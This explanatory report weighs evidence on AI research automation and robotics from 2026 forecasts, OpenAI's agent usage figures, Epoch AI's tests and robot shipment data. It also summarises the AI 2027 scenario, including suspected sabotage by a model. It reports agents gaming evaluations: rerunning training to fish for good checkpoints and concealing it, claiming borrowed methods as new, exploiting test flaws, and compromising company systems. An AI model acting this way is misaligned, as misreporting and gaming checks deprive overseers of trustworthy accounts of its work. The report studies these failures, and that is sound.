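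Reed thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do with internal models. Reed expects progress to depend on customers and on whoever owns data about real work. An AI company might even take over whole industries one at a time to get that data. Outsiders would find all of this much easier to see than a research project in a data centre.

### How forecasts moved in November 2026

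Several people who had expected a slower or broader process changed their forecasts within a few weeks. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

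Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 AI could barely solve school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 it had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel acknowledges that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions or founding new fields. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. The company can test thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work, even if nobody understands why. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

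Patel still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He now expects a system with narrow research skills to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects the resulting models to have broad skills. This nearly reverses the order he described in 2025.

Christiano's forecast moved too. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (16 November 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He pointed to the same two developments as Patel, the mathematics results and METR's finding (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI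 takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His main short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI development itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

This forecast is hard to reconcile with the kind of warning Christiano described in 2018. World output is nowhere near doubling every four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the takeoff could still count as slow, provided that building robots and power plants took long enough for a four-year doubling of output to finish before the first one-year doubling began. But most of that growth would come after superintelligence, too late to warn anyone about it.

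Erdil's forecast changed less. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI to need about another 30 years to do everything a remote worker can. Metacast's listing of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, adds that Erdil and a co-founder considered an intelligence explosion implausible, though they expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. By November 2026, Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and had debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, on Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their forecasts.

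| | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% | Over 50% |
| Main date | Full automation by 2040 (median) | AI research fully automated in 2027 (slightly more likely than not) |
| Expected in 2027 | AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed | Superintelligence |

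Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving its own software for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it could. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up after AI automates research, and problems such as slow learning to disappear fairly quickly. They agreed that even a 20% chance of narrow, fast automation is high enough to require serious planning, so someone who shares Erdil's expectation of broad, gradual automation still has reason to prepare for it.

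Patel and Christiano were both reacting largely to the same mathematics and the same METR study, so their revisions are not independent evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that they should have changed their views months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. Others did not change their views. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith doubts that the debate should focus on such an explosion. Smith had earlier published a guest post in which Ramez Naam argued that none was imminent.

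### Freelance projects and missing jobs

If AI is automating work broadly, it should be getting better at ordinary jobs as well as at research. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the index, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

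A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is strong evidence that AI's abilities are spreading beyond research and programming. It also counts somewhat against Reed, because the projects are real work and people set the standard. But Anthropic puts two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at only about 21%, so the highest score may be ahead of what most businesses were using. Freelance projects are also defined in advance and end with a result to hand over, while employees often have to find out what needs doing and remember what went wrong last time. A client who gets a bad result three times in five still needs someone to check everything. The index has no matching score for AI research, so it can't show whether AI is further ahead in research or in freelance work.

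Employment data show less change. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

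AI is unlikely to explain the whole fall in white-collar employment, because the fall is measured from two and a half years before the Remote Labor Index appeared. Even when the index appeared, the best agent failed at nearly every project. Chatbots may have let some teams hire fewer people, but agents that could replace whole employees came much later. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

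Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show an effect, since chatbots can do much of their staff's work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but it is small for a period of almost three years. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

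Nothing like the large waves of displacement that Erdil and Barnett expected before AI transformed research has happened so far, while METR has already found AI speeding up research at one leading company. This favours the usual forecast, but only modestly, because employers can take years to reorganise around a new tool, whereas an AI company can give a new model to its researchers the day it finishes training. AI might therefore already be able to do a large share of the office work that people still do. This would show up late in employment figures, and outsiders would see no redundancy notices if a company quietly stopped recruiting.

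## How much AI research is automated: OpenAI's records and Epoch AI's test

Employment figures are slow to show the effects of AI, but an AI company can count what its own agents do each day. OpenAI published such counts in September and November 2026, and they show agents finishing a growing share of the tasks its researchers give them. In October, Epoch AI published a test in which agents had to carry out a whole research project alone, and they did badly.

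### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, the company announced that it had succeeded. By "research intern" it means an AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days.

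OpenAI reached this conclusion "according to our measurements". It published trends in agent use, code, experiments and task success, but no score that the system had to reach. The definition doesn't specify a success rate either, so a system that finished one in ten three-day tasks would fit it about as well as one that finished nine in ten. The longest tasks for which OpenAI discusses success rates would take a person four to eight hours.

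OpenAI's next target is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). People would still supervise it, so meeting the target would not mean OpenAI could do without its staff.

For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August their output had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This probably understates planning,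 because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence.

### What OpenAI counted

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The October figure was $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers the company's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Daily use at the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Some of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models.

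OpenAI also compared how long agents run with how long researchers work. The agents' total overtook the researchers' in the summer, and by mid-August it was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here is eight hours, so one agent running day and night adds three agent-workdays per day. Running time doesn't measure how useful the work was, and some of what the agents did may have been of little use.

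Growth in use suggests that agents are spreading faster in research than in other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues compared OpenAI employees, who all had access to the same tools. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's monthly output of AI-written text grew more than 50-fold, compared with 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role. This fits the forecast that research will be automated first, though more text doesn't necessarily mean more finished work.

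The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company acknowledges that its computing power had also grown. Some of those experiments were also unrelated to making models more capable. In late July and early August, after agents had compromised the company's research systems, most of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its Astra models was used to test new safety and security measures.

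The most convincing sign of automation in the September report, though a small one, is a drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Agents seem to have replaced some of this human help, since researchers who got useless advice from an agent would presumably go back to asking colleagues.

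### Success on delegated tasks

The November report has more direct evidence. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures are estimates. In its September report, OpenAI says an AI agent reads the records of researchers' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and looks for evidence of whether the task succeeded. The September success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those are probably more often open-ended tasks, where success is hard to define, so the rates may overstate how often the agents succeed. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two sets of figures should not be treated as one trend.

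OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could greatly affect the overall success rate because success varies so much between tasks. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring is one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But OpenAI reports that researchers were also handing over longer and more complex tasks, which would lower the rate.

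Delegating a task to an agent can save time even at a low success rate if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person starts again from scratch whenever the agent has failed. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves about an hour per task on average. At 25%, it saves 25 minutes. But if checking takes an hour, delegating at 25% loses 15 minutes, so the time saved depends heavily on whether researchers can trust an agent's reports on its own work.

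### Epoch AI's attempt to have a discovery repeated

In Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, agents do a whole research project, from having an idea to showing that it works. In the first round, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Reinforcement learning for code and mathematics usually trains a model on a single score for each attempt, such as whether its program passed the tests, which doesn't show which line was wrong. SDPO also uses text feedback, such as an error message. The model reassesses its attempt with the message included, and training makes its first answers more like what it would write after seeing the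 message.

Owen and Bye tested two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, which is one AI chip running for 125 days, and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch then compared their improvement with SDPO's:

Share of SDPO's gain = (agent's score − existing method's score) ÷ (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

Only Sol improved on the existing method. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. For example, if the existing method scored 40 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 43. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older techniques that Sol had access to.

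Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the good scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will typically score about 51.5. According to the agents' own records, they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them. Both agents described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

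Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper during training, so Epoch could no longer test whether they could invent the method, but it could still test whether they could implement it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

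The test covers only one project and sets a high standard, since SDPO worked well enough to publish and researchers presumably try many ideas that don't. Owen and Bye don't report how a human researcher would have done with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and many might also have failed. The test shows that these agents couldn't replace a successful research team, but it is weaker evidence about how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

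### Why both results can be right

The same model can do well on tasks and badly on a project. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the tasks that would take a person about 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. That estimate counts an attempt as a failure if Sol exploited a flaw in the test. METR caught Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI's automated estimates could be too high if its agents exploit similar flaws and the classifier misses it.

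Part of the difference is that errors accumulate. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 46% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. At 79% per step, it will do so about once in 11. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so these odds are too pessimistic. But a researcher who corrects the agent after each step can finish the project every time and still save hours of work, which is why OpenAI could benefit a lot from agents that would fail on their own.

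Before delegating a task, a person has also decided that the question is worth asking, picked out a part with a clear endpoint, and guessed that an agent could do it. Epoch's agents had to make those decisions themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found the same split between engineering and judgement. The researchers took two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the same questions. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two sets of results and rejected both. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, kept pursuing dead ends and strayed from their instructions. A second model failed in the same ways.

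Epoch AI saw a milder version in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the organisation's regular tasks, and the best two met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. But models had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

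### How far the automation has got

OpenAI's and Epoch's evidence suggests that automation of AI research has started and already covers a good deal of the engineering, while people still make most of the choices. OpenAI's researchers don't seem to think they have reached what Cotra calls parity, where losing the AIs would hurt more than losing all the humans. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is a lot to give up for a tool, but at parity they would give up the whole team.

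People's lead over AI in research ideas may be shrinking. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement, and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

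Between March and October 2026, the odds of agents completing two-to-four-hour tasks unaided nearly tripled, from about 0.30 to 0.85. By a rough extrapolation, if the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks unaided by March 2028, the target date for an automated researcher. The figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks is almost the same. An agent with a 92% chance of success at each step would still complete ten steps in a row only 43% of the time, so an automated researcher would also have to get much better at catching its own mistakes. The extrapolation assumes that better agents caused the improvement, which OpenAI's data can't establish.

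Agents could therefore do most of the work in AI research well before they could do all of it. If so, AI research would be more automated than robotics and factory work for some time before it was fully automated.

### What an outsider can check

OpenAI chose its own measures, and nobody outside the company can see the sessions they are based on. Outsiders can look up the list prices and see that OpenAI changed its method between reports, but they can't recalculate the 46%. The company gave no date for its next update. It has an obvious interest in looking successful, although its motives are probably mixed. On the same weekend as the September report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

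An independent group with a few thousand dollars to spend on chips could run a test much like Epoch's. The SDPO paper and its code are public, and so were the models. Epoch's staff discovered the false claims of success because they could read everything the agents had done. OpenAI's researchers can read their own agents' work too, but the public sees only the resulting percentages.

Epoch's type of test also goes out of date quickly. Once models have been trained on the paper that reports a discovery, the testers need a newer discovery, and the agents need time to attempt it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished writing up its results for the earlier models. And Epoch can't test a model that a company uses only internally. For example, on 6 October 2026, three days before Owen and Bye published, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal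 model.

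## Robots and factories in 2026

Robots leave more public evidence than research agents, because somebody has to ship and install them. In 2026, factories have millions of conventional industrial robots, mostly arms fixed in one place, and the number is growing steadily. The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but there are still few of them and most don't work in factories.

### Industrial robots

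The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, in *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). They installed over 600,000 during the year, compared with the IFR forecast of 575,000 cited in Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI*. The total rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. At 9% a year, the total takes about eight years to double, while Forethought estimates that robots that build one another would double in about one year.

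Factories worldwide now have one industrial robot for every 66 workers. South Korea has the highest ratio, with one for every nine. China has the most robots, around 2 million according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). These figures don't show how much of the work machines do, since one welding arm might replace several people or none. The ratios cover only manufacturing, so they leave out the mines, building sites and power plants that AI production depends on.

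The IFR's count also leaves out much of the automation in chip factories, because it includes only multipurpose arms that owners can reprogram and that move along at least three axes. In the most modern chip factories, vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers between machines, and workers rarely handle the wafers. People still install and repair the machines, investigate faults and adjust the process. A chip factory could therefore need very few people for routine work and still add little to the robot count. It would also be far from what Cotra calls adequacy, because without people to make repairs, production would stop once enough machines had broken down.

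### Humanoid shipments

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research that the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). About 16,000 were installed in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The total for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 is about 54,000 humanoids, or roughly 1% of the number of industrial robots.

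Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. IDC put the figure at nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The definitions may differ, for example on whether a human-shaped torso on wheels counts. But all three research firms agree that shipments at least tripled in a year.

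Most of these robots went to places where a mistake does little harm. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 robots, some presumably for trials. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

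Smart Analytics Global gave a quite different breakdown, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments, according to TechNode (2026). The two breakdowns might still be compatible if "commercial" includes robots hired to perform at events such as shop openings. An outsider who saw only the 70% figure could easily conclude that humanoids had already moved into factories.

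Smart Analytics Global expects almost 60,000 shipments and $1.6 billion of revenue for all of 2026, or about $27,000 per robot. That is below the lowest price in Davidson and Hadshar's payback calculation, which assumed a robot that could do any manual job. A robot built for shows or laboratories may be much cheaper than one that could withstand years of factory work, so the average price is a poor guide to how soon a robot worker would pay for itself.

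### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had done a version of bin-picking in two car plants. The robot, Apollo 2 from the American company Apptronik, ran DeepMind's new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It had to take metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

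The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could easily be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would very probably be above 94%.

Even a true rate of 96% might be too low for a car plant. If that rate applies to each bracket and a container holds ten, about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake, unless the robot or a worker caught it. Speed could matter just as much, because a robot that took a minute over each bracket might hold up the line even if it never made a mistake. The trial covered only one job, so it doesn't show how well the robot would handle an unfamiliar one. It also doesn't show how often the robot would need repairs over a year of shifts.

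DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 other tasks in the laboratory and found that it worked 20–30% faster than its predecessor. It was also much more reliable at some tasks, with success rates rising from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). But the robot still failed about half the time at brushing rubbish into a dustpan.

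Hands remain a weak point, as Lee argued. In DeepMind's tests of the previous model in July, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* contrasts this with arms with simple grippers, which scored 74–90% on picking up objects, sorting tools and inserting parts. Factories can often choose the gripper, so poor hands may delay humanoids more than factory automation overall.

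A good sense of touch may also matter less than Brooks thinks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household tasks, who had expected robots to need better sensing to do them. Robots completed them within months. The company Physical Intelligence had its robots insert keys and spread peanut butter guided only by cameras. But people had to operate a robot remotely hundreds of times to teach it each task, so this isn't the fast learning that Cotra's forecast depends on.

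### Language models that control robots

General language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which they operated a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote from these. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

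Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model always walked the robot to its goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of its other 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. This looks a lot like Moravec's paradox, since the models could work out the sum or the melody but struggled to pick up a sock.

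The scored attempts took place in new rooms, but the models had already practised all the tasks. The simulation also leaves out problems that would matter in a factory, such as worn motors and damage from falls. In one set of trials in *RoboColiseum*, another simulated test, a language model took an average of about 32 minutes to follow an instruction, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When the researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58 minutes.

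Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained to move the robot. In *RoboColiseum*, language models did better than specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it badly until the researchers told it to use the handles.

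That gap may be closing quickly. By late November, general language models ranked first and second in an index of robot-control software, ahead of all the specialised systems, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that tests such software. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 17% of the benchmark tasks at first, on 25% a year later, and on 43% three months after that.

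Playground's headline figure is a more than ninefold gain in three months in the odds of beating π0, an older robot-control model. Those odds rose from 11:1 to about 104:1 by November, so the share of comparisons won rose only from 92% to 99%. Robots are still slow, and most of the tests on real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that if the recent pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. But three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially since much of the gain came from two new models.

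These results make the usual order of automation look less certain. If every new general model is also better at controlling robots, advances in AI research could improve robotics within weeks of a model's release. That supports Binder's view that AI could master AI research and robotics at almost the same time.

### Robots that help make robots

An industrial explosion depends on robots making robots. Conventional robot arms have helped to build other robot arms for decades, while people design, supply and maintain the factories. Humanoids have contributed much less. Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, both plan production lines that use robots. But the research firm Omdia estimates that each company shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). At that volume, even a fully automated line at either company would have added little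 to world supply.

For now, humanoid robots may improve the next generation more by recording data than by assembling parts. A worker steers a robot through a task, and developers use the recordings to train a model that can control many robots. This is a kind of feedback loop, but each new skill requires more human work.

The presence of robots on a robot assembly line shows little about how much of robot production is automated. Suppose a plant employs 200 people to assemble humanoids, and its suppliers employ another 2,000 to make the motors, gears, batteries and chips. Replacing all 200 assemblers would empty the plant of people but remove only 9% of the human work. A better measure would be the hours of human labour behind each finished robot, including the suppliers' hours. If that number fell by half every year, robot production would be moving towards full automation, even if people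 still worked at the plant.

### Plans and results

Humanoid sales have grown faster than some analysts expected. In June, Fortune reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that China would sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. China has almost certainly passed that already, since its companies make over 95% of the world's humanoids and its customers buy over 85%. The use of humanoids in factories has grown much more slowly. In April, IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, while manufacturing and logistics had only early pilots.

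GXO, a logistics company, plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in its warehouses, but only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations in each use, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The companies have worked together since 2024 and will expand their trials in 2027. If the robots meet the targets, the first deployment will start in North America in late 2027 and the full rollout will take up to four years. Even 1,000 would be a small number compared with the about 117,000 new professional robots for transport and logistics that the IFR counted in 2025 alone.

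Car plants are also still testing humanoids. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reported field tests at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and experts' warnings that the robots may not deliver the promised efficiency gains. This fits Lee's argument that simpler machines can do most factory jobs more cheaply. Investors may be having doubts too. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock market listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of humanoid companies to go public.

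Smart Analytics Global and IDC both forecast yearly shipments of around 500,000 robots by 2030. Shipments would have to double about every 16 months to reach that from 60,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière thought factories could make at least three times as many by then if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so both firms seem to assume that no such breakthrough will happen soon.

### What outsiders can follow

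Outsiders can learn a great deal about robots and factories without anyone's permission, but each source has a different delay and misses different things.

| Signal | When it reaches outsiders | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Factory permits | Usually months or years before production | How many people the plant will need |
| Satellite images | Soon after construction starts | Anything under the roof |
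| Humanoid shipments | About two months after the period ends | Whether the robots do useful work |
| Industrial robot counts | About nine months after the year ends | Other machines, and better software |
| Trade data | Weeks to months | Robots that stay in the country |
| Job figures | Months, after employers have reacted | Output that grows with the same staff |
| Tests of public AI models | Days to weeks after a release | Internal models, wear and repairs |

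Permits give the earliest warning of a new factory, but the warning is shorter where construction is quick. At the fastest pace of construction in China, a factory might start production before the previous year's robot count was published. Satellite images could confirm that a factory exists and show how many lorries visit it. A half-empty car park might suggest automation, but it might equally mean that the workers come by bus.

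Trade data can show which countries are getting robots before anyone publishes a count. China exported 11.32 billion yuan ($1.675 billion) of robots to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to customs figures from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). But if Chinese customers buy over 85% of the world's humanoids, most humanoids never cross a border and so don't appear in trade data. A country that wanted to build an automated army or industry could also keep its robots out of export figures by using them domestically.

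The biggest gap in these signals is software, which can make installed robots more useful. Google worked with Boston Dynamics on a model that lets robots read complex gauges. A robot that already patrols a power plant with a camera could start reading gauges after an update. Another model can adapt to a completely new type of robot with a few hours of data, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

The same could happen to the 5 million industrial robots. If AI took over the costly planning of their movements, giving many of them new tasks could become worthwhile. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that general AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot, though they still respond slowly and may be less reliable than established systems. Robot shipments could stay flat while this happened. Outsiders might notice output per worker rising in factories that had bought no new machines,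 but that would also happen if AI were directing the workers. Outsiders would have to go inside the factories to find out which it was.

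## The AI 2027 scenario and the arguments about secret automation

Robot factories leave public traces, but a company could automate its research inside data centres that already exist. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues in April 2025, describes how this might happen and who would know about it at the time. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival a few months behind.

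The story has two endings, which split in October 2027 when a committee votes on whether to keep using a model that may be working against the company. The dates here come from the ending where the committee votes to continue, which Kokotajlo and colleagues found more plausible.

### Research in 2027, factories in 2028

The scenario measures acceleration with a progress multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier leaves out the supply of chips, which accounts for about half of AI progress and keeps growing at its usual rate. At a multiplier of 10, AI progress as a whole is therefore only about five times as fast.

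| Date | Inside OpenBrain | US government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 | A few dozen officials know, then the company briefs security agencies | Has only weaker models |
| March–May 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding; multiplier of 4 | The President and advisers see an early version | Learns nothing new |
| June–July 2027 | Multiplier of 10 | Protects the company from rivals' calls for regulation | Gets the weaker Agent-3-mini as the company announces human-level AI |
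| August–September 2027 | AI can do all AI research; multiplier of 25, then 50 | Plans for an arms race and for an AI that escapes control | Doesn't know that Agent-4 exists |
| October 2027 | Safety staff suspect Agent-4 of sabotage | Joins a committee that oversees the company | Reads about Agent-4 in a leaked memo |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 beats people at every cognitive task | Senior officials consult it for hours a day | Uses products it designed |
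| 2028 | Agent-5 controls the company's computing power | Waives rules in special zones for factories | Can use Agent-5 and see the factories |

By Cotra's definition, AI research in the scenario is well past parity by June 2027. Removing all the people would halve its speed, while removing the AIs would cut it by 90%, from a multiplier of 10 to 1.

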